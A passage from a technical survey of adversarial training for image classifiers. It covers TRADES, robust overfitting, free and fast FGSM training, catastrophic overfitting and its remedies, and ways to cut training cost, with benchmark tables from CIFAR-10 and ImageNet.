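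Nobody has shown that a large loss of accuracy is unavoidable on photographs at the usual perturbation budgets. Progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that much of the early loss came from the training methods and the amount of data, though a small part may be unavoidable.

### TRADES and the choice between the two accuracies

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives developers a direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up, which PGD training does not. It first splits robust error into two parts. The first is pictures the network gets wrong even without an attack, and the second is pictures it gets right but that lie within the attack budget of the boundary with another class. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues measured, the first part is 12.75% of pictures and the second about 41%.

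The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

```
min over θ of  E(x,y) [ L(f(x), y)  +  β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]
```

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities the network gives the classes for picture x, and x′ is any picture within the budget of x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original picture, and lowering it improves clean accuracy. The second term measures how much an attacker can change the network's output, and lowering it pushes the class boundaries away from the training pictures. The second term does not use the true label y, so a developer can also compute it for unlabelled pictures.

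The program finds x′ by using PGD to maximize the disagreement between the two outputs. It first adds a tiny amount of random noise to the original picture, because the disagreement there is exactly zero and has no slope for PGD to follow.

The weight β sets the exchange rate between the terms. (Zhang and colleagues wrote it as 1/λ.) At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. At a very high value, the second term dominates, and a network can satisfy it by giving every picture the same answer. In between, Zhang and colleagues measured these results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, under a 20-step attack:

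| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

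With a Wide ResNet and β set to 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, while the network from Mądry and colleagues had 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack. A good part of this difference of nearly ten points depended on when training stopped, though most researchers had taken it as evidence of a much better training method.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary deep learning, developers usually train for as long as their compute budget allows, because longer training rarely lowers test accuracy. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that partway through adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set starts to fall while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. They named this robust overfitting.

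On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to fall soon after epoch 100, when the training program first lowered the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update. It peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. The largest drop was on ImageNet, where further training of a public robust model reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3% to about 14.5%. Gentler learning-rate schedules made the decline smoother but didn't prevent it, and they lowered the peak. Larger networks reached higher peaks but also overfitted.

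The remedy is early stopping. The developer sets aside some training pictures, attacks them at regular intervals during the run, and keeps the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy on them. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and reached 53.1% robust accuracy with a small network, compared with 53.3% for the version that scored best on the test set. Attacking 1,000 pictures once per epoch adds only about 2% to the attack computation, and ending the run at the peak saves the remaining epochs.

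They then applied early stopping to plain PGD training and reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES using the same kind of network and the same attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. The published TRADES model came from near the peak, so its original lead over PGD training was largely due to stopping early. TRADES remains useful for its adjustable weight, but it had no clear advantage in robust accuracy in this test.

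Rice and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting by penalising large weights, blanking out patches of images and blending pairs of images. When training ran to the end, none of these methods matched early stopping alone. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images did better, reaching 59.8% accuracy under attack.

With enough data, robust overfitting largely disappears. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the best CIFAR-10 network appeared around epoch 87 of 400 without extra pictures, but at the end of the run with 20 million computer-generated ones. Robust overfitting probably also explains part of the wide gap between training and test accuracy that Yang and colleagues found, since their networks had fitted the training pictures almost perfectly.

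### Attacks and changes outside the training budget

The figures so far come from testing networks against the same kind of change they were trained on. Robustness to that kind does not guarantee robustness to others, even when the only difference is how the change is measured. Besides the per-pixel limit, researchers often use a limit on the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues used an L2 limit of 128/255 alongside the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255. An attacker under the L2 limit can shift a single pixel value by 128 levels, sixteen times the per-pixel limit. An attacker under the per-pixel limit can shift all 3,072 values by 8 levels, which produces an L2 change of about 443/255, more than three times the L2 limit.

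Training at one budget also doesn't guarantee robustness at a larger one. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier keeps its 95% accuracy at any budget below 1. Above 1, the attacker can flip the reliable feature, and the classifier is no longer protected. Photographs have no such single threshold, but Shafahi and colleagues attacked networks trained at 8/255 with a budget of 30/255. The attack still caused mistakes, and the altered pictures had started to look like the class that the network wrongly predicted. A person might hesitate over some of them too, so a wrong answer at that budget no longer clearly shows a flaw in the network.

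Training a network specifically to withstand rotations and shifts can make it more robust without reducing its accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture. An ordinary network had 94.6% accuracy on clean pictures but only 0.2% under the worst combination of rotation and shift. They trained another network on the most harmful of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture, and it reached 95.0% on clean pictures and 73.9% under the worst combination. Real objects appear at different angles, so this training also teaches the network something useful about ordinary pictures, whereas precisely chosen changes to thousands of pixel values have no such counterpart in nature.

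The evidence on natural corruptions such as noise and fog is more mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Yin and colleagues that per-pixel adversarial training makes networks fit the fine, rapidly varying parts of the data at the expense of the broad, slowly varying parts. Fog and poor lighting change a picture broadly and smoothly, so an adversarially trained network may do no better on them than an ordinary one, and may do worse. The training is more likely to help with grainy noise, which more closely resembles the attacks used in training.

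The loss of accuracy can also be uneven across classes, which an average doesn't show. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures in each of its ten classes, and the robust network that Shafahi and colleagues tested made 776 more mistakes on clean pictures than the ordinary one. The average would be the same whether those extra mistakes were spread evenly, at about 78 per class, or all fell in one class. Yang and colleagues warn that an average can conceal failures on rare classes, and suggest requiring a method to preserve accuracy on each class. Classes that differ only in fine detail seem most at risk, since adversarial training teaches the network to ignore small differences.

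### Side effects on other tasks and other models

A robust network may be a better starting point for new tasks, even though it is less accurate on the task it was trained for. In transfer learning, developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a smaller dataset. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary networks on twelve such datasets.

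In the simplest form of transfer, the developer keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only a new final layer. Robust networks had higher average accuracy than standard ones on all twelve datasets, though the difference was tiny on some. They scored 95.50% against 81.29% on CIFAR-10, and 81.16% against 60.08% on CIFAR-100. When Salman and colleagues retrained every weight, the advantage shrank to 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, and it disappeared on several datasets. Robust networks were also better starting points for finding and outlining objects in photographs.

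This may be because adversarial training forces a network to rely on features that people also use. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels that most affect a robust network's loss tend to trace the object in the picture, while for ordinary networks they look more like noise. Salman and colleagues consider the cause unsettled.

To get these gains, a developer has to choose the right perturbation budget for training. The best L2 budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that tasks with finer detail need smaller budgets. When they removed the fine detail by shrinking the images in every dataset to CIFAR-10 size and enlarging them again, the datasets responded to the budget in much the same way. Each budget needs its own adversarial training run on ImageNet, so searching from scratch would take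 a lot of compute, but later users can use the models Salman and colleagues released.

Black-box attackers prepare their adversarial examples on a substitute network, called a surrogate. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues noticed that these attacks worked better when the surrogate was robust. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 84.39% accuracy on attacks prepared against an ordinary network, but only 66.00% on attacks prepared against a robust network trained with TRADES.

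Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested this more widely in December 2025. They adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet, then selected eight surrogates and sixteen larger targets, half of each robust and half ordinary. They attacked 2,000 pictures at a budget of 16/255 and measured how many the targets still classified correctly:

| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
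|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks from robust surrogates did more damage than attacks from ordinary ones to both ordinary and robust targets, and they damaged robust targets the most. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks learn to rely on similar features, so an attack on one also works on the others. Adversarial training still helped when the attacker used an ordinary surrogate. In that case, robust targets kept 48.09% accuracy, compared with 32.88% for ordinary targets.

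The budget was four times RobustBench's ImageNet budget, so the damage at normal budgets is probably smaller. Still, a developer who tests a robust network only with attacks transferred from ordinary networks will overestimate its protection. Keeping the network private offers limited help, because attackers can download a public robust network or train their own surrogate.

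## Cheaper training with fewer attack steps, 2019 to 2026

Taking fewer attack steps reduces the computation PGD training needs, but models trained with plain FGSM, which takes a single step, had failed against multi-step attacks. From 2019, researchers found ways to keep most of the robustness of PGD training while using a single step, or no passes beyond those of ordinary training.

### Free training

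Extending the backward pass for the weights as far as the pixels takes little extra work, and it gives the slopes that an attack needs. Shafahi and colleagues based "free" adversarial training on this. One backward pass allows only one attack step, so the program trains on the same batch m times in a row and improves the attack each time:

```
for each batch, m times in a row:
    run x + δ forward, then run one backward pass
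    θ ← θ − τ · (slopes of the loss for θ)
    δ ← clip( δ + ε · sign(slopes of the loss for δ), −ε, ε )
```

Here τ is the learning rate. The program divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of updates stays the same. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 epochs, with eight updates on each batch. PGD-7 also makes eight pairs of passes per batch, but it updates the weights only once.

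The saving involves some compromises. Each attack step is slightly out of date because it uses slopes from before the latest weight update. When a new batch arrives, the program starts from the changes it made to the previous batch, which contained different pictures. Repeating a batch might also make the network forget earlier ones. To test this, Shafahi and colleagues repeated batches in ordinary training, without any attack. Clean accuracy fell as m grew, but even at m = 16 it stayed above that of a network trained with PGD-7.

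Their CIFAR-10 results with a Wide ResNet, at a budget of 8/255, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training took about a seventh as long as PGD-7 training and produced models that were slightly more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it did better on both measures, with 62.13% clean accuracy and 25.88% robust accuracy.

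On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on four P100 GPUs, or less than 200 GPU-hours. It reached 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% under attack with perturbations of up to 2/255. Kannan and colleagues had used about 7,600 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU, though they tested their network against perturbations eight times larger.

Free training didn't match PGD on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with two PGD steps had 64.1% clean and 36.4% robust accuracy, compared with 60.2% and 31.9% for free training, but the PGD run took 3.46 times as long. Free training on a larger ResNet-152 nearly closed the gap and, based on Shafahi and colleagues' relative times, took about 30% less time than two-step PGD on the ResNet-50. However, the larger network needs more computation to classify each image, so a developer with many users could lose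 that saving.

YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), which Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues also published in 2019, reduces the computation within each attack step. A change to the picture affects the rest of the network only through the first layer, so YOPO runs the calculations for that layer several times for each full backward pass. When Shafahi and colleagues gave free training the same wider network and larger batches as YOPO, the two methods had nearly equal robust accuracy, at 48.03% and 47.98%.

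### FGSM from a random start

Free training and plain FGSM training both take full-size FGSM steps, but only free training produces robust networks. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training almost never starts its attack from the original image, because it carries over the previous changes. They guessed that this explained the difference, and tried FGSM from a random start. Their program shifts each pixel by a random amount within the budget of 8/255, takes one step of 10/255 using the gradient at that point, and clips the total change to 8/255. It then updates the weights on the attacked images.

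This needs two backward passes per update, compared with one for free training, but it doesn't need to repeat batches. Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary networks quickly. A cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily to a peak and then falls back to zero, lets training finish in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the calculation with shorter numbers, which recent GPUs handle faster.

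All the runs below used these techniques, a small ResNet-18 and a single GPU. The test was a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's changes | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
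| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that training with FGSM from a random start is as effective as PGD training. This holds against the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for their PGD-7 network, but the PGD-7 network in Wong and colleagues' table was 4.6 points more robust than the FGSM one and took five to six times as long to train.

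The evidence for parity is better on MNIST. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on two small networks to find which digits the network would read correctly under every permitted change. With changes limited to a tenth of the brightness range, the solver confirmed 96.8% of digits for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. This is stronger evidence than surviving an attack because it rules out gradient masking, but the solver was too slow for larger changes or for networks trained on photographs.

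### How much the cheaper attack saved

Wong and colleagues also measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7 with the speed-ups | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8, with the speed-ups | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM from a random start with the speed-ups | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

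The last row is about 780 times faster than the first, mostly because of changes unrelated to the attack. PGD-7 itself became 284 times faster. Using fewer epochs contributed a factor of about 20, and the remaining factor of 14 came from faster arithmetic and from replacing the original Wide ResNet with a much smaller network. The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of the new schedule, because nobody had looked for the shortest schedule that would bring the original code to 45%.

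Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM cut training time by a further factor of 2.8. FGSM's epochs were four times faster, but it needed 15 of them to reach the target, compared with 10 for PGD-7. Free training had the fastest epochs, but it gained less from the cyclic learning rate and was no faster overall than PGD-7.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with FGSM in 12 hours on four consumer GPUs, while free training took 52 hours. Both methods reached about 43% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, but free training had higher clean accuracy, 64.4% against 60.9%. Part of the speedup also came from general techniques here, such as using small images in the early epochs. When free training used the same techniques and about the same computation, its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 27.8%, against 30.2% for FGSM. Wong and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the techniques for free training.

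### Catastrophic overfitting

The two FGSM runs with 0.00% robust accuracy in the earlier table first became fairly robust, then lost all of that robustness within a few epochs. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes very good at classifying the FGSM examples it trains on but fails completely against an attack with several steps. Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, a slower decline that also affects PGD training.

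A developer who watches only the training figures may mistake the collapse for progress, and clean accuracy usually doesn't reveal it either. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Detecting the collapse takes little computation. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five PGD steps on a single batch of training pictures and stopped training if robust accuracy had suddenly dropped. With this check, the run that started from the original picture ended with 38.86% robust accuracy, and the run with the 16/255 step ended with 40.38%. But training stopped so early that clean accuracy was only about 71% in both, compared with 84% for the best FGSM run.

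### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought a random start worked because it gave the network more varied examples. Without one, FGSM moves nearly every pixel to the limit of the budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD-10 and then pushing every pixel's change to the limit. These examples gave 50.64% robust accuracy when used for training, compared with 50.48% for standard PGD-10, so training on smaller changes wasn't necessary for robustness.

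They proposed instead that a random start makes the whole perturbation smaller. With a budget of 8 levels and an upward step of 10, a pixel that starts at −8 ends at 2, and any pixel that starts above −2 stops at the limit of 8. Over all starting points, the typical change (the root mean square) is about 7.1 levels instead of 8. With a step of 16, every pixel reaches the limit wherever it starts, so the changes are as large as in plain FGSM. This explains why that run collapsed too.

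If perturbation size is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a fixed step of 7/255 from the original image and reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM at the full step. All three runs used early stopping.

Smaller changes help because FGSM relies on the loss being locally linear, meaning that its slopes are nearly the same throughout the region the change covers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, which compares the slopes at a picture with those at a random point within the budget. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. A new network starts with high alignment, about 0.85 for a ResNet-18,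 so FGSM training works at first.

They also saw the collapse under FGSM training in a small network, where they could identify the cause. The network had one layer of four filters, which are small patterns that it slides across the picture. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

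On CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest perturbation budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed at larger budgets. At 16/255, FGSM with a random start and early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10.

### GradAlign and later remedies

To keep the loss locally linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss:

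```
GradAlign penalty  =  1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y),  ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) )
```

Here η is random noise within the budget, and cos is the gradient alignment described above. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the two points have the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. FGSM training with this penalty avoided collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Robustness still declined slightly in long runs, so catastrophic and robust overfitting seem to need separate remedies.

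GradAlign uses up much of the time that FGSM saves. Its penalty is computed from gradients, which must be differentiated again to update the weights, and this makes FGSM training about three times slower. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) later measured training times of 3.02 hours for GradAlign and 2.34 hours for PGD-10. GradAlign is also unnecessary at small perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255.

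N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds almost no computation. It starts from random noise that can exceed the budget, takes the FGSM step and leaves out the final clipping, so the network trains on some images perturbed beyond the budget. This also prevents collapse on the usual benchmarks, so reducing the size of the perturbation can't be the only remedy.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a warning sign of the collapse. Shortly before it, a few abnormal adversarial examples appear, which are images whose loss is lowered by an attack meant to raise it. The proposed remedy, AAER, adds a penalty that discourages these examples and takes negligible extra computation.

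Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a flaw that makes a network respond to a hidden trigger pattern instead of the object in the picture. This could explain why a collapsed network sometimes classifies FGSM examples more accurately than clean pictures, because the attack pattern may reveal the correct label. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights.

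### A comparison under equal conditions

Most of these methods came with their own training settings, so published scores are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same network, the same 100-epoch schedule and no extra data. They ran each method three times. These are some of their average CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Seconds |
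|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

NuAT takes one attack step and adds a penalty on changes in the network's outputs, calculated over a whole batch. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but these methods surpass it only when PGD is trained without weight averaging, the practice of keeping a running average of the weights during training. The one-step methods all used weight averaging, so PGD with weight averaging, in the last row, is the fairer comparison. NuAT comes within half a point of that version in 42% of the time.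 In 2020, the gap between FGSM and PGD-7 was 4.6 points.

Some of these methods vary so much between training runs that a developer who trains only one network can't count on getting the average result. Robust accuracy for FGSM from a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM. ELLE, another penalty meant to keep the loss locally linear, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points, which probably means that at least one run collapsed.

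### A stricter loss for the same attack

A program can also get more robustness from a weak attack by changing how it measures the damage. You and Lee keep the one-step attack but replace the training loss with an upper bound on it. Let z be the network's raw output scores for the original picture, and z′ its scores for the attacked one. Their loss is:

```
L(z)  +  (z′ − z) · ∇L(z)  +  ¼ ‖z′ − z‖²
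```

The first term is the loss on the original picture. The second estimates how much the change in scores raises that loss, assuming the loss's slopes stay constant. The third adds a margin for curvature. The usual loss is a convex function of the scores with a curvature of at most ½, so the sum is never smaller than the true loss on the attacked picture.

Suppose the true class scores 2 and the only other class scores 0. The loss on the original picture is 0.13. An attack reverses the scores, which raises the true loss to 2.13. The three terms of the bound are 0.13, 0.48 and 2.00, so the bound is 2.60. The bound penalises any large movement of the scores, even when the network's answer stays correct, which tends to flatten the loss around each picture.

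On CIFAR-10, the new loss raised the AutoAttack accuracy of N-FGSM from 45.17% to 47.00%, reduced its clean accuracy by about half a point and lengthened training from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. This AutoAttack accuracy was close to the 48.33% of PGD-10 without the new loss, and training took less than a third as long. But the new loss also raised PGD-10 to 49.91%, so training with the stronger attack still gave higher AutoAttack accuracy.

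With FGSM from a random start, the bound reduced accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48%. You and Lee suggest that this attack often finds misleading examples, and that smoothing the loss around them is harmful. Their timings are only a rough guide. They report 0.86 hours for FGSM from a random start and 0.58 for N-FGSM, though the two methods need the same number of passes and took almost the same time in Pan and Yao's tests.

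### Hidden tuning costs

Reported training times leave out failed runs. In Pan and Yao's tests, one N-FGSM run took 28% as long as a run of PGD with weight averaging, so if a developer needs four N-FGSM runs to find settings that work, they take longer than one PGD run. PGD needs tuning too, but its robustness is much less likely to collapse to zero at the usual budget.

*SORA* argues that many fast methods hide such costs. Its experiments applied each method's best published settings to new datasets and networks. The table shows results at a budget of 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and a 100-class version of ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

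| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.54%, 0.42% | 15.98%, 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86%, 1.90% | 49.38%, 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43%, 1.89% | 48.26%, 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88%, 35.54% | 57.26%, 18.56% |

N-FGSM and AAER worked on CIFAR-10 but gave almost no protection on PathMNIST. Tuning their settings either failed to fix this or made them perform much worse on other datasets, such as CIFAR-10.

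The SORA method starts from the observation that a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 was still accurate against FGSM at 6/255, but much less accurate at 2/255, where the perturbation is smaller. The network had learned to classify correctly near the points where the training attack usually landed, but a region of wrong answers remained between those points and the original image, and a multi-step attack can find it.

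SORA therefore varies the size of the attack step. For each batch, it compares the slopes before the attack step with those after it. The second set comes from the backward pass that updates the weights, as in free training, so it takes almost no extra computation. The program uses the comparison to keep a running estimate v of how linear the loss is, where 1 means perfectly linear, and sets the largest step for the next batch:

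```
largest step = the smaller of  16/255  and  0.02 / (1 − v)
```

When v is above about 0.68, the largest step is capped at 16/255. It falls to 0.04, or about 10/255, when v is 0.5, and to about 5/255 when v is zero. The program picks a random step between zero and this maximum for each number in the picture, so the attack doesn't always produce the same change.

On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the maximum step, so adjusting the step hardly mattered. On PathMNIST it adjusted the step constantly, and removing the adjustment lowered robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 45.56% to 17.23%.

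The same comparison of gradients can provide early warning of a collapse. In one FGSM run, gradient alignment began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. That would leave time to change the step size or restore earlier weights, whereas a check at the end of each epoch can come too late.

SORA used the same settings in every experiment, which is good evidence that it needs less tuning. But its inventors chose the datasets and ran the rival methods themselves, and Pan and Yao did not include it in their comparison.

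### Training without input gradients

All the methods described so far compute slopes for the pixels. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* shows that a program can find some of the harmful directions without computing these slopes. The method applies to networks whose layers multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

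For a given list of numbers z, ReLU has the same effect as removing the part of z along one direction, v. If z is (3, −4), ReLU gives (3, 0), which is z without its part along (0, 1). The program finds v from z during the forward pass, then traces each v back through the weight matrices to a direction in pixel space. A network with L layers gives at most L − 1 such directions, while an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The training loss penalises the network for responding strongly along these directions, so training doesn't require running an attack.

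Adversarial changes seem to lie largely along these directions. On MNIST, removing the part of each change along them reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

The method adds computation equivalent to 2.8 PGD steps to training. It takes 8.7 times less computation than training with the 40-step attack often used for MNIST, but more than a one-step method such as N-FGSM. In these tests, the budget is the L2 norm of the change as a percentage of the image's L2 norm. The method matched three-step PGD training up to a budget of 2%, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. It fell behind at larger budgets because larger changes alter which values ReLU sets to zero, and the directions no longer describe the network well.

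These budgets are small. Shifting every value by 8/255 in a picture of uniform medium brightness changes each value by about 6%. The method has no results on photographs, so for now it is mainly evidence that robust training at very small budgets doesn't require an attack.

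## Cheaper training by reusing a trained model

One-step attacks reduce the computation per epoch of adversarial training, but they still run in every epoch. A developer can also save computation by starting with a network that ordinary training has mostly trained already and attacking it only at the end. Another option is to train one robust network adversarially, then use it to train others without any attack.

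### Starting the attack late

Early in training, a network's weights are far from their final values, so training on attacks computed from them may help little. Gupta and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They took a finished PGD-trained Wide ResNet and gave it test pictures attacked using its weights from earlier epochs. It classified pictures attacked with the early weights almost as well as unaltered ones. The attacks became much more harmful only around epoch 100 of 155, when the learning rate first dropped.

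Delayed adversarial training uses ordinary pictures until the training loss levels off, then switches to pictures attacked with PGD-10 for the rest of the run. It switches when the loss for an epoch is within a set percentage of the average over the previous few epochs. The switch has to come before the learning rate drops, because after that the weights change too little to adapt to the attacked pictures, and both clean and robust accuracy suffer.

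These are the results for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255:

| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack from the start | 14.7 | 86.8% | 46.5% |
| Delayed attack | 7.8 | 87.9% | 47.4% |
| Attack from the start, early stopping | 10.9 | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| Delayed attack, early stopping | 4.1 | 87.9% | 51.2% |

With early stopping, the delayed run took 38% as long as the run that used attacked pictures from the start, and its network was 3.8 points more robust. The network is probably more robust because it spends fewer epochs on attacked pictures, which reduces robust overfitting. Delaying the attacks saved about as much time on smaller networks, but some of them lost a point of clean accuracy.

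The saving depends on the share of adversarial epochs that a developer can replace with ordinary ones. If an adversarial epoch takes r times as long as an ordinary one, replacing a share f of the epochs saves f × (1 − 1/r) of the training time. Here r is 6.7, so the 47% saving without early stopping means about 55% of the epochs were ordinary. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the schedule, the saving fell to 28%. The 15-epoch schedules that Wong and colleagues used would probably leave even fewer adversarial epochs to replace.

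*Ignition Phase* found a much lower limit on the number of ordinary epochs. In a 100-epoch schedule with a 20-step attack, replacing the first 10, 20 or 30 epochs with ordinary ones saved 8%, 17% or 25% of the training time without reducing robust accuracy. Replacing 50 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 40.1% to 36.8%. The learning rate may explain why Gupta and colleagues could replace more. They held it constant for the first 100 epochs, whereas the *Ignition Phase* schedule lowers it gradually from the start, halving it by epoch 50.

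*Ignition Phase* reports that with 20 ordinary epochs, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.6% to 71.3%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed almost level, at 36.7% against 36.3%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.4. But the full runs were weak. Plain PGD training, also with 100 epochs, reached 44.3% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, so a developer with a well-tuned full run might benefit less. Neither method has results on ImageNet.

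### Fine-tuning a finished network

If adversarial training has little effect once the learning rate has dropped, a developer can raise the rate again. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) take a network that has completed ordinary training and train it on PGD examples for only ten epochs. The learning rate starts low, rises over the first few epochs and then falls quickly. The low start lets the network adapt to attacked pictures without forgetting ordinary ones, and the fast fall leaves little time for robust overfitting. In their tests, holding the rate at each level for longer made this overfitting worse.

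They compared their networks with full PGD runs under a 20-step attack. The accuracy columns give clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Data and budget | Full PGD run | Time | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.25%, 45.84% | 5,418 min | 88.15%, 51.7% | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 62%, 20.5% | about 5,000 min | 68.15%, 23.29% | 486 min |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 68.0%, 45.0% | about 280 h | 69.5%, 43.0% | 32 h |

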